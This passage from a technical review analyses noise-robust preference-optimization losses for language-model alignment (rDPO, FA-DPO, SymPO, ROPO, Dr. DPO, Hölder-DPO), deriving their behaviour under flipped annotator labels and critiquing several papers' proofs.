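The problem comes from combining rDPO's correction with the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the correction also works for other losses, including IPO's squared loss (g − 1/2)². The corrected IPO loss is g² − g/(1 − 2ε) plus a constant, which always has a minimum. At ε = 0.2, the correction only raises IPO's target for g from 0.5 to 0.83.

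### Misjudging the flip rate

The true flip rate of a real dataset is rarely known. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-tolerant loss, cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preferences to be noisy, whether they came from human annotators or language models. With a range this wide, the assumed rate can be far from the true one. The table shows each loss's target value of p at different assumed flip rates when the true rate is 20%.

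| Assumed ε | cDPO, true 95% | rDPO and exact, true 95% | rDPO and exact, true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 0.80 |

An assumed rate below the true one corrects only part of the damage. If the assumed rate exceeds the share of labels recorded against the preferred response, the target rises above 1, which no probability can reach, so the pair has no finite optimum. That share is 0.23 for the 95% pair, and an assumed rate of 0.3 gives it a target of 1.18. For a 99% preference the share is 0.21, so even a small overestimate is enough to cause this on strong preferences.

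When the target is out of reach, both losses make the policy overconfident, but the margin grows ever more slowly under the exact likelihood. With that loss, the average push on the 95% pair drops below 0.001 by the time the margin reaches 5. Under rDPO, the push never falls below 0.18, and the expected loss has no lower limit.

In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. On HH-RLHF they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, although Im and Li cite reports of more than 25% noise in that dataset. The two figures need not conflict, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, and with unlimited data every assumed rate below one half gives the same sign. Tuning for accuracy therefore selects the ε that works best for training, which may be far from the true flip rate.

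Wang and colleagues claim that overestimating the flip rate does no harm with UDPO, and they recommend setting the assumed rate high enough to cover any plausible noise. Their proof assumes that every true preference is 100%. The correct margin is then infinite, so a loss that pushes the margin toward infinity reaches the right answer. They illustrate the claim on a single pair of this kind, with flip rates of 20% and 40%. The result does not hold for pairs on which annotators really disagree. In the table, a 60–40 split becomes 80–20 when the assumed rate is 0.4.

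They also write that rDPO lacks this tolerance. Under their own assumption, however, rDPO also pushes the margin toward infinity. The difference is that its loss does not level off. Their experiments on HH-RLHF favor high settings for a version of UDPO rescaled to a peak weight of 1. But they measured win rates, which compare the quality of two models' responses, not whether a model has learned preferences of the right strength.

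### A separate flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues' Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) allows for errors that depend on content by putting their pair-specific flip probability, ε_x, into the exact likelihood. A logistic regression predicts ε_x from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, perplexities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this flip model and updating the policy.

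The gradient weight has the same formula as before, with ε_x in place of ε. At ε_x = 0.5 it is zero, so the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 0.5 it is negative, and training moves the policy toward the opposite of the recorded label. A pair with ε_x = 0.8 and a margin of zero has weight −0.3, which gives the same update as reversing the label and using a flip probability of 0.2. cDPO and rDPO apply the same ε to every pair, so they cannot reverse only some of them.

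The method must separate flips from preferences, which the likelihood alone does not always allow. A recorded share of 77% fits a 95% preference with 20% flips and an 85% preference with 11% flips equally well. It also fits the reverse of the first case, a 5% preference with 80% flips. Replacing every p by 1 − p and every ε_x by 1 − ε_x leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a good policy with few flips cannot be distinguished from a reversed policy with many using the data alone.

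Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same policy as clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true preferences. No theorem covers learning the policy and the flip model together. Fitting the flip model is the convex logistic regression they describe only if every true preference is certain. For an uncertain preference, the loss has the same non-convex shape in the logit of ε_x as the exact likelihood has in g, because the loss is symmetric in p and ε_x.

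The alternating procedure therefore depends on a good starting point. Xu and colleagues first fit the flip model in a warmup phase, using what the policy learns early in training. They tested the warmup with 20% simulated flips on HH_Golden, a dataset whose preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. Accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warmup and 77% to 85% without it.

The features are averages and absolute differences, which stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so ε_x cannot depend on which response the annotator truly preferred. FA-DPO therefore cannot represent the earlier case in which careless reading flips more of the judgments that favor short answers than of those that favor long ones.

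In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues generated flips with a logistic model built on the same kinds of feature and reversed every label whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed this way, a one-billion-parameter model reached 70.8% accuracy on clean test pairs with FA-DPO, 54.1% with the best competing method and 51.9% with DPO. The setup suits FA-DPO because the features fully determine which labels are wrong, although Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving its flip model only the length features. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate of 66.9% was no better than DPO's 67.0%.

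## Bounded and symmetric losses

cDPO, rDPO and the exact noisy likelihood all require an estimate of the flip rate ε. A symmetric loss does not. Its values at opposite margins always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = C.

Suppose the policy has margin g on a pair when the label is correct. Random flips reverse the label with probability ε, so the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g)
= (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + ε(C − ℓ(g))
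= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εC.

Averaged over all pairs, the loss on noisy labels is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the loss on clean labels, plus a constant. If ε is below 1/2, a policy with a lower loss than another on clean labels also has a lower loss on noisy ones, so the same policy is best for both. This holds even when the policy is too inflexible to match every preference. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this result from classification theory to build Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), a variant of DPO.

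rDPO reaches a similar result by subtracting a correction that depends on ε. Applying the same correction to a symmetric loss gives (ℓ(g) − εC)/(1 − 2ε), which only rescales the loss and shifts it by a constant.

The flips still raise the data needed by about the same factor as with rDPO. They also slow training. At a flip rate of 40%, the average gradient is a fifth as large as it would be without flips, so the policy needs about five times as many steps at the same learning rate to move as far.

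### Flip rates that vary

The proof holds only if ε is the same for every pair. If each pair has its own flip probability ε_x, the expected loss becomes (1 − 2ε_x)ℓ(g) plus a constant, and the factor can no longer be pulled out of the sum over pairs. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of labels on easy pairs and 40% on pairs with very similar responses. The easy pairs then count four times as much as the similar ones, which matters whenever reducing the loss on one kind increases it on the other. If ε_x exceeds 1/2, the factor is negative and training favors the wrong response.

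Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to two flip rates, one for labels that should favor the first response in a pair and one for labels that should favor the second. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, so one can shuffle the positions at random, which averages the two rates into one. This works if the original order of the responses is unrelated to their content.

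A symmetric loss fails in a case that Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate the extension, where an annotator favors GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's response is always listed first and is better 40% of the time. The annotator never reverses a judgment for GPT-4 but reverses 40% of those for GPT-3. The average flip rate is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and random flips at that rate would leave GPT-4 with 45% of the recorded wins. The biased annotator instead gives it 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, so the recorded majority is wrong and training with a symmetric loss reproduces the error. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors are independent of content, and they expect real annotators to make more mistakes when responses are similar.

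### The sigmoid and ramp losses

The simplest bounded symmetric loss is 1 − p, known as the sigmoid loss. Its weight, p(1 − p), is the same at g and −g. Differentiating the symmetry condition shows that every smooth symmetric loss has this property. A flipped pair at margin −3 and a clean pair at +3 both have weight 0.045, so if a fifth of the pairs are flipped, they supply a fifth of the total weight, compared with 83% under DPO.

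SymPO's other main option is the ramp loss:

max(0, min(1, 1/2 − g/2)).

It falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of +1 and is flat elsewhere. The weight is 1/2 inside this range and exactly zero outside it. With β = 0.1, a pair stops affecting training once the policy's log-ratio gap exceeds 10 in either direction. (The code printed in the paper clips 1/2 − g instead of 1/2 − g/2, which halves the range.)

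A symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line. If ℓ(g) is convex, then so is ℓ(−g), but ℓ(−g) = C − ℓ(g) is also concave, and only a straight line is both. The straight-line loss 1 − g is called the unhinged loss, and it has no lower bound. It gives every pair the same weight throughout training, so flipped pairs never gain weight, but pairs the policy has already learned keep their full weight.

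### SymPO's guarantee

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a symmetric loss improves on the reference model, meaning that its responses have a higher average true reward. The first step is to show that it is enough to get the order of the responses right. Let W = π/π_ref be the factor by which training changes a response's probability. The average of W under the reference model is 1, so

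average reward under π − average reward under π_ref = Cov(r, W),

where the covariance is taken over responses from the reference model. If W is higher for every response with a higher true reward, the covariance is positive.

The second step is to show that the loss produces this order. If annotators truly prefer a response with probability q, its expected symmetric loss is (2q − 1)ℓ(g) plus a constant. For the sigmoid and ramp losses, this expected loss is lowest at a positive margin when q is above 1/2 and at a negative margin when q is below 1/2. Random flips don't move the preference probability across 1/2.

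The theorem assumes that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward, that every pair of responses can appear in the data, and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. It also assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. Even then, it guarantees only some improvement, which could be very small.

Plain DPO nearly qualifies for the same guarantee, but it can fail when the dataset compares some pairs much more often than others. For example, suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards 15, 10, 5 and 0, and nearly all comparisons are A against D, B against C, and C against D. With 20% of labels flipped, the better response wins about 80% of the comparisons for each pair, however large the reward gap. DPO places A 1.39 above D, but it places B 1.36 above C and C 1.36 above D. This puts B 2.72 above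 D, and therefore wrongly above A. The sigmoid loss avoids this error at its optimum because larger margins reduce it on every pair, and all the margins can grow together when the four responses are in the right order.

However, that optimum is an extreme policy. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so it reaches its minimum only at infinite margins, where the policy puts all its probability on the best response regardless of β. The ramp loss can reach its minimum at finite margins, as long as the margin between each response and the next best is at least 1.

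### ROPO's mixture

ROPO combines the logistic and sigmoid losses. Its full method also filters out suspect pairs and uses rejection sampling. Nishimori and colleagues give the loss as

(4α/(1 + α)²) · [−log p + α(1 − p)],

with α = 14, the value used in the original ROPO paper. The gradient weight is

(4α/(1 + α)²) · (1 − p)(1 + αp).

The weight reaches its maximum of exactly 1 at p = (α − 1)/(2α), which is 0.46 for α = 14, or a margin of −0.14. As the margin becomes more negative, p goes to zero and the weight falls to 4α/(1 + α)², or about 0.25, so a strongly contradicted pair keeps about a quarter of the maximum weight. ROPO's loss is neither redescending nor bounded, because it keeps rising by about 0.25 for each unit that the margin falls.

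This limits the influence of flipped pairs less well as the policy becomes more confident. With 20% flips and margins of ±3, the flipped pairs have 37% of the total weight, less than half their share under DPO. At margins of ±6 they have 87%, because the sigmoid part has almost vanished for both flipped and clean pairs, leaving mostly the logistic part. In return, a clean pair that the policy has badly misjudged still gets a usable gradient.

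### The power loss

Another way to move between the logistic and sigmoid losses is the power loss,

(1 − p^k)/k,

which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed for classification in 2018 as generalized cross-entropy. (They write the exponent as q, which here already stands for the true preference.) Its gradient weight is p^k(1 − p). As k approaches zero, the loss becomes −log p and the weight becomes 1 − p, as in DPO. At k = 1 it is the sigmoid loss.

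For any k above zero, the loss cannot exceed 1/k. The weight peaks at a margin of log k, then falls toward zero as the margin decreases further. The peak is at −2.3 for k = 0.1, −0.69 for k = 0.5 and 0 for k = 1. A small exponent k therefore has little effect on moderately contradicted pairs. At a margin of −5, the weight is 0.60 for k = 0.1, compared with 0.08 for k = 0.5.

A flipped pair at margin −m has e^((1 − k)m) times the weight of a clean pair at margin +m. This ratio is e^m for DPO (k = 0) and 1 for the sigmoid loss (k = 1). When k is greater than 1, the flipped pair has less weight than the clean one.

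With unlimited data and a flexible policy, the loss has a simple effect on preferences when k is below 1. Setting the average push to zero gives

log-odds learned = log-odds recorded / (1 − k).

At k = 0.5, the power loss doubles the log-odds. When 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 95% appears in the data as 77%, and the power loss turns it into 92%. A true preference of 60% appears as 56% and becomes 62%. This doubling happens to offset much of the weakening caused by the flips. But plain DPO with β halved would learn the same policy, so any further benefit of the power loss must come from how it behaves when the data or the policy is limited.

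### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, arrived at nearly the same loss from a different direction. Their method, Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), is based on distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on a reweighted version of the data instead of the data as recorded. Dr. DPO chooses the weights that maximize the average of log p, while a penalty of β′ times the KL divergence keeps the reweighted data close to the original. The best weight for each pair is proportional to e^(log p/β′) = p^(1/β′), and substituting these weights gives the loss

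−β′ log E[p^(1/β′)],

where E is the average over the dataset.

Dr. DPO's reweighting maximizes log p, which is minus the DPO loss, so it selects the best case, although Wu and colleagues describe the reweighted data as the worst case, the usual target of distributionally robust optimization. A true worst case would put more weight on the pairs with the highest loss, including those with flipped labels, but Dr. DPO puts less weight on them. In an example from the paper, two pairs have log p of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second has a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1 their weights are about 2 and 0. At the default β′ = 1 they would be 1.42 and 0.58.

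On the full dataset, the Dr. DPO loss has the same minimizer as the average power loss with k = 1/β′. Because −β′ log is decreasing, minimizing the Dr. DPO loss means maximizing the average of p^(1/β′), which is the same as minimizing the average power loss. The default β′ = 1 corresponds to the sigmoid loss, β′ = 2 to k = 0.5, and a very large β′ to plain DPO. Wu and colleagues also find that the best β′ falls as the flip rate rises, as one would expect if a larger k gives more protection.

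They also prove a bound, which they interpret as an upper limit on the policy's loss on an ideal, correctly ranked dataset. However, the proof bounds the average of log p from above, and negating it to get a loss reverses the inequality. The Dr. DPO loss is therefore, up to a constant, a lower limit on the loss on any nearby dataset, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the policy does well on the correct labels.

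### Does Dr. DPO redescend?

Differentiating the Dr. DPO loss gives each pair the weight

p^(1/β′)(1 − p) / E[p^(1/β′)].

As the policy contradicts a label more strongly, p goes to zero. The clean pairs keep the denominator well above zero, so the weight also goes to zero and Dr. DPO is redescending. Its influence function goes to zero too, because flipped pairs enter the condition for the optimum only through the gradient of p^(1/β′), which vanishes with p as long as the gradient of the margin stays bounded.

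Fujisawa and colleagues state the opposite. In Theorem 3, they list Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending, and they report that its influence levels off at a nonzero constant, as DPO's does. But in their own method, Hölder-DPO, the factor p^γ makes the influence vanish, and Dr. DPO has the same factor when β′ = 1/γ.

The disagreement can be traced to what the average E covers. Fujisawa and colleagues' general formula makes the influence proportional to the average gradient of the loss over flipped pairs. That works for a loss defined on one pair at a time, but the Dr. DPO loss is the logarithm of an average. Evaluated on a single flipped pair, the logarithm and the power cancel:

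−β′ log p^(1/β′) = −log p.

This is the DPO loss, whose influence does not vanish. As defined, the Dr. DPO objective averages over the whole dataset. The cancellation does not occur there, so Theorem 3 does not hold for that objective.

It comes closer to describing Dr. DPO in practice, because Wu and colleagues' pseudocode takes the average within each training batch. With one pair per batch, the method is exactly DPO. In larger batches, a flipped pair gets more weight if the rest of its batch is also flipped. With β′ = 1, 20% flips and margins of ±3, the flipped pairs have the following share of the total weight, averaged over random batches:

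| Pairs per batch | Flipped share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 64 | 20% |

Dr. DPO's robustness depends on how many pairs the code averages at once, which can be smaller than the nominal batch size. In one of their experiments, Fujisawa and colleagues processed four pairs at a time and accumulated the gradients over eight groups, for a nominal batch size of 32. If they computed Dr. DPO's average within each group, they tested a less robust version than one that averages over all 32 pairs.

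### The price of ignoring the flip rate

A symmetric loss cannot be calibrated, because its expected value is minimized at the same point for every q above 1/2. A 95% preference with 20% of labels flipped produces the same distribution of labels as a 77% preference with no flips. Without more information, a loss whose optimum does not depend on the flip rate must therefore have the same optimum for both preferences.

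Calibration, in turn, limits how much a loss can protect against flipped pairs. The optimum lies at p = q for every q only if the weights at opposite margins satisfy w(−m) = e^m · w(m). A flipped pair then outweighs an equally confident clean pair by a factor of e^m, just as in DPO, even if the loss is bounded and redescending. The Brier score, (1 − p)², is both bounded and redescending, but when a fifth of the pairs are flipped and the margins are ±3, the flipped pairs receive 83% of the weight, as they do in DPO.

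The table compares the losses at these margins. It also shows the probability each loss would assign, with unlimited data, to a response that wins 60% of the recorded comparisons.

| Loss | Weight at −3 | Weight at +3 | Flipped share at 20% flips | Probability learned from a 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% | 60% |
| Power, k = 0.5 (Dr. DPO, β′ = 2) | 0.21 | 0.05 | 53% | 69% |
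| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 37% | 88% |
| Sigmoid (Dr. DPO, β′ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20% | 100% |
| Power, k = 2 (Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5) | 0.002 | 0.04 | 1% | 100% |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | no weight on any pair | 73% or more |

Training with the sigmoid loss approaches the 100% limit slowly. The average push on a pair is (2q − 1)p(1 − p), so strong preferences grow faster than weak ones. If each pair has many labels and its own parameters, then by the time the model assigns the correct probability to a 95% preference, it assigns 77% to a 60% preference. Stopping early preserves some of the difference between strong and weak preferences, but longer training eventually erases it, and the model treats a 60–40 split among annotators as unanimous agreement.

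When k is above 1, the outcome also depends on where training starts. With k = 2, the loss for a 60% preference has minima at p = 1 and p = 0. A policy that starts below p = 0.4 on that pair moves toward the wrong answer, even though most labels favor the right one.

The sigmoid loss can downweight difficult pairs with correct labels along with flipped ones. Suppose a policy learns from most of its data that longer answers are better, and this gives a margin of −4 on a question where the short answer is correct. The sigmoid loss gives that pair a weight of 0.018, while DPO gives it 0.98. If training on that pair alone had to correct the mistake, bringing the margin back to zero would take over twelve times as many small steps with the sigmoid loss as with DPO. The sigmoid loss gives a difficult pair little weight only after training on other pairs has moved the policy away from its label.

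Finally, training with the sigmoid loss can get stuck in a local minimum. Consider a policy with a single parameter θ, three clean pairs with margin θ and one flipped pair with margin −4θ. The average loss approaches its lowest value, 0.25, as θ goes to infinity and the policy ranks all three clean pairs correctly. But training starts from the reference model at θ = 0, where the flipped pair's gradient outweighs that of the three clean pairs combined because its margin changes four times as fast. Small gradient steps therefore take θ to −0.28 and no further, leaving a loss of 0.49 and all three clean pairs ranked wrongly. DPO also ranks the clean pairs wrongly, at θ = −0.11, but that is the global minimum of its convex loss.

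## Density power and Hölder divergence losses

The sigmoid, ramp and power losses change the penalty on each pair directly, whereas Fujisawa and colleagues change the divergence that DPO minimizes.

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times and a share s of the recorded labels favors the first one. If the policy gives that response probability p, the average DPO loss is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p),

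and the KL divergence between the recorded labels and the policy's probabilities is

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

The DPO loss and the KL divergence differ by an amount that depends only on s, so training with DPO minimizes the KL divergence, which reaches zero at p = s. The logarithm makes this divergence sensitive to surprising labels. A label the policy gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, a label at 0.01% adds 9.2, and the loss has no upper limit. Hölder-DPO replaces log p with the power p^γ, which hardly changes between 1% and 0.01%.

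### The Hölder divergence

Takafumi Kanamori and Hironori Fujisawa (not the Fujisawa of Hölder-DPO) introduced the Hölder divergence in statistics in 2014. Let P be the distribution of the data, Q the model and γ a positive exponent. Define

A = the average of Q^γ over data drawn from P,
B = ∫ Q^(1+γ).

The divergence is

D(P‖Q) = S(P‖Q) − S(P‖P), with S(P‖Q) = φ(A/B) · B.

Here φ can be any continuous function with φ(1) = −1 and φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ) for all h ≥ 0. The name comes from Hölder's inequality, which gives A^(1+γ) ≤ B^γ · ∫P^(1+γ). Together with the condition on φ, this yields

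S(P‖Q) ≥ −A^(1+γ)/B^γ ≥ −∫P^(1+γ) = S(P‖P),

so the divergence is never negative.

Fujisawa and colleagues consider two choices of φ:

- φ(h) = γ − (1 + γ)h gives the density power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. Its S is γB − (1 + γ)A.
- φ(h) = −h^(1+γ) gives the pseudo-spherical score, which is equivalent to the γ-divergence. Its S is −A^(1+γ)/B^γ.

The first function is the tangent line to the second at h = 1, so the two divergences nearly agree when the model is close to the data. For a normalized model, the density power divergence divided by γ approaches the KL divergence as γ goes to zero.

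The pseudo-spherical score and the density power divergence both limit the effect of outliers. If the model is multiplied by a constant ξ, the constant cancels in the pseudo-spherical score but remains in the density power divergence, where fitting it estimates the share of clean data. Fujisawa and colleagues choose the density power divergence because they want that estimate.

To apply it to preferences, they take P to be the distribution of recorded triples (a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one) and Q to be σ(g). But σ(g) is a distribution over the two possible labels of a given pair, so its values do not sum to one over all triples. This makes no difference to DPO, because the logarithm turns the missing factors into an additive constant. With powers, the factors remain multipliers, so the loss depends on whether one outcome is a label or a whole triple.

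### The influence theorem

For a loss defined on single pairs, the influence of flipped pairs is proportional to their average loss gradient at the clean optimum. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO adds one factor to DPO's gradient. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the flipped pairs, they find that the influence is proportional to the size of

the average over flipped pairs of σ(g)^γ · ∇ℓ(g),

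where ℓ is the DPO loss. At a margin of −4, DPO's weight is 0.98. With γ = 2, the extra factor is 0.0003, so the pair has almost no influence.

A corollary in the Hölder-DPO paper establishes that the method passes the influence test. As the margin g of a flipped pair goes to minus infinity, σ(g)^γ goes to zero, and so does the pair's influence. This requires ∇log π to stay bounded and to change no faster than a fixed rate as the parameters change. Without a bound, the gradient could grow fast enough to offset the decrease in σ(g)^γ.

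The proof has a gap. At the clean optimum, the gradient of the objective is the sum of two terms, one averaged over the clean data and one from the integral B. Fujisawa and colleagues infer that each term is zero, but only the sum has to be. In the density power case, the omitted term leaves a constant influence even when the flipped pairs completely contradict the policy, because flipped pairs replace clean ones and the model therefore fits 1 − ε times the clean distribution. Fujisawa and colleagues describe this mismatch elsewhere and correct it with the multiplier ξ. The loss in their code avoids this problem because it averages both terms over the same pairs.

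An influence function describes only small amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the model can match the clean distribution exactly and that flipped pairs lie in its tail, meaning the average of σ(g)^γ over those pairs is close to zero near the correct parameters. The flipped pairs then contribute almost nothing to the objective, whatever their share of the data.

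Random flips satisfy this assumption only when true preferences are strong. Suppose annotators truly prefer a response with probability q. A flipped label usually contradicts the majority, but flipping a minority vote produces a label that agrees with it. With γ = 2, the averages of σ(g)^γ at the correct probabilities are as follows.

| True preference q | Average over clean labels | Average over flipped labels |
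|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The assumption that flipped labels are improbable under the correct model fails for a 60–40 preference, where they are nearly as probable as clean ones. The assumption also applies only near the correct model. Training starts from the reference model, where every pair has p = 0.5, so flipped pairs are no less probable than clean ones.

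### From the integral to the code

The term B is an integral over every possible prompt and pair of responses, which nobody can compute. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the recorded pairs. The loss on one pair becomes

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ).

The public code repository of Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), *HolderDPO*, gives exactly this formula as a two-line replacement for the DPO loss. Because the loss is a simple average over pairs, its gradient, unlike Dr. DPO's, does not depend on how the pairs are grouped into batches.

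Fujisawa and colleagues call the approximation coarse and suggest importance sampling as a possible improvement. It also estimates something other than B. An integral counts every outcome once, while an average over the data counts common outcomes more often than rare ones. For the two labels of a single pair, B contains

p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ),

and the average over the data instead gives

s · p^(1+γ) + (1 − s) · (1 − p)^(1+γ).

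The recorded share s, which includes the flips, has entered a term that should depend only on the model.

The consequences follow from differentiating the loss in the code. They are derivations from the formula, and Fujisawa and colleagues do not claim them. The gradient weight is

w(g) = γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)².

The theorem's factor p^γ is there, multiplied by (1 − p)² where the theorem has DPO's 1 − p. For a strongly contradicted label, the second factor of 1 − p is close to 1 and changes little. For a clean pair at a margin of +3, it is 0.047 and cuts the weight by a factor of 21. The code therefore protects less against flipped pairs at a given γ than the theorem's factor suggests. A flipped pair at −m outweighs a clean one at +m by

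e^((2 − γ)m),

where the theorem's weight would give e^((1 − γ)m). Flipped and clean pairs count equally at γ = 2 in the code, but at γ = 1 according to the theorem.

| Margin g | DPO | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 0.066 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

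The weight peaks at p = γ/(γ + 2), which corresponds to a margin of log(γ/2). At γ = 1, the most heavily weighted pairs are those the policy mildly misranks, and at γ = 4 they are those it already ranks correctly.

### What the exponent does

At γ = 1, the loss is −2p + p², or (1 − p)² − 1, which is the Brier score minus a constant. It is therefore calibrated to the recorded labels as well as redescending. For the 95% preference recorded as 77%, it is minimized at p = 77%, as the DPO loss is.

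At γ = 2, the default in the paper's experiments, the loss is

−(3p² − 2p³).

The expression in brackets rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and its values at p and 1 − p add up to 1. The loss is therefore symmetric, so random flips at any rate below one half leave the best policy unchanged, even without the tail assumption. This symmetry explains the resistance to heavy random flips better than the influence theorem does.

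A recorded share of 60% pushes p toward 100%, as it does with the sigmoid loss. On clean data, the loss therefore favors a policy that differs from the clean distribution, which is the theory's target.

Other exponents below 2 rescale the log-odds. Setting the average push on a pair to zero gives

log-odds learned = log-odds recorded / (2 − γ).

This is the same rule as for the power loss, with k = γ − 1. When 20% of labels are flipped, the exponent that exactly restores the true preference is 1.41 for a 60% preference, 1.59 for 95% and 1.71 for 99%, so no single setting corrects all of them.

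The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which a fifth of the pairs are flipped and the margins are +3 for clean pairs and −3 for flipped ones. The last column shows the probability that a model trained with the loss would learn from unlimited data when the true preference is 95% but the flipped labels make it appear as 77%.

| γ | Flipped share of the weight | Probability learned from a 77% share |
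|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 99% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 69% |
| 1 | 83% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 100%, starting from a margin of zero |

The first two rows show a side effect of the approximation. In the theory, γ = 0 is ordinary DPO, but the loss in the code does not approach DPO as γ shrinks. Divided by γ, and apart from a constant, it approaches −log p + p, which has weight (1 − p)². That loss gives flipped pairs a larger share of the weight than DPO does, and it produces weaker preferences. Lowering γ below 1 as a precaution gives less protection than using DPO.

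Above γ = 2, as with the power loss for k above 1, the result for a pair depends on where it starts. The average push favors the response with the larger recorded share only if its margin is above

−(log-odds recorded)/(γ − 2).

Below that point, training moves toward the other response. At γ = 4 and a recorded share of 60%, the threshold is a margin of −0.20, or p = 0.45. The reference model has a margin of zero, so training that starts there moves toward the majority response if the pair has its own parameters. A real policy also learns from other pairs. If these have already pushed p down to 0.40, training on the pair's own labels lowers it further, even though most of those labels are correct. The policy's early estimates matter more as γ rises.

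Hölder-DPO also learns more slowly than the sigmoid loss from a correct label that the policy strongly contradicts. At γ = 2, Hölder-DPO takes about 58 times as many small steps as DPO to raise a single pair's margin from −4 to zero, while the sigmoid loss takes over 12 times as many as DPO.

### Why redescending is not enough

At γ = 1, Hölder-DPO passes the influence test but gives flipped pairs as large a share of the weight as DPO does. Both results can hold because the influence test raises the contradiction on the flipped pair without changing H, which measures how firmly the clean pairs hold the parameters in place. Random flips affect the same kinds of pairs that the policy learns its preferences from. As the policy grows more confident, the clean pairs also lose weight, and at γ = 1 they lose it faster than the flipped pairs do.

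For the same reason, a small term in the objective can move the optimum a long way. The clean gradients cancel at the clean optimum, so even a small additional push moves it. At γ = 1, a flip rate of 20% moves the optimum from 95% to 77%, even though the flips look as if they were nearly in the tail: the average of σ(g)^γ over flips of the 95% preference is only 0.095, compared with 0.905 over clean labels.

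Redescending does help when wrong labels contradict the policy much more strongly than correct labels agree with it. Suppose clean pairs have a margin of +1 and a few flipped pairs have a margin of −6. DPO gives each flipped pair 3.7 times the weight of a clean one, while the Brier score gives it about a twentieth of the weight. This could happen if most comparisons are close and the errors fall on obvious cases. Handling random flips requires limiting the weight of a flipped pair relative to a clean pair of equal confidence, which Hölder-DPO does only as γ approaches 2.

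Earlier work on classification also found that changing the divergence does not guarantee robustness to random label errors. In *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*, Wei and Liu (2020) trained classifiers by maximizing a divergence between the joint distribution of predictions and labels and the product of their marginals. They showed that with two classes and error rates e₊ and e₋, the objective they optimized, when computed on noisy labels, equals (1 − e₊ − e₋) times its value on clean labels plus a bias term.

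The bias is zero for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Training on noisy labels therefore produces the same classifier as training on clean ones and does not require knowing the error rates. Other divergences, including Jensen–Shannon and Pearson χ², are robust only under further conditions.

When the two labels are equally common, total variation equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. Random flips at rate ε multiply that distance by 1 − 2ε for every classifier, which shows why total variation is robust to them. Symmetric losses are robust for the same reason. They also share its limitation, because accuracy depends on which response is preferred but not on how strongly.

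### The full density power loss

For a preference pair, the intractable integral is avoidable. If one takes the two responses as given and treats only the label as random, B is a sum over two outcomes. The full density power loss on one pair is then

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γ[p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ)].

It differs from the loss in the code only by the last term, γ(1 − p)^(1+γ), and costs almost nothing extra to compute. Its gradient weight is

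γ(1 + γ) · p(1 − p)² · [p^(γ−1) + (1 − p)^(γ−1)].

The term in square brackets has the same value at g and −g. The remaining factor gives a flipped pair at −m exactly e^m times the weight of a clean pair at +m, so the loss is calibrated for every γ. The loss is bounded and redescending for every positive γ, and when divided by γ it approaches DPO as γ goes to zero, as expected from the theory. At γ = 1 and γ = 2, it is the Brier score apart from scale and a constant.

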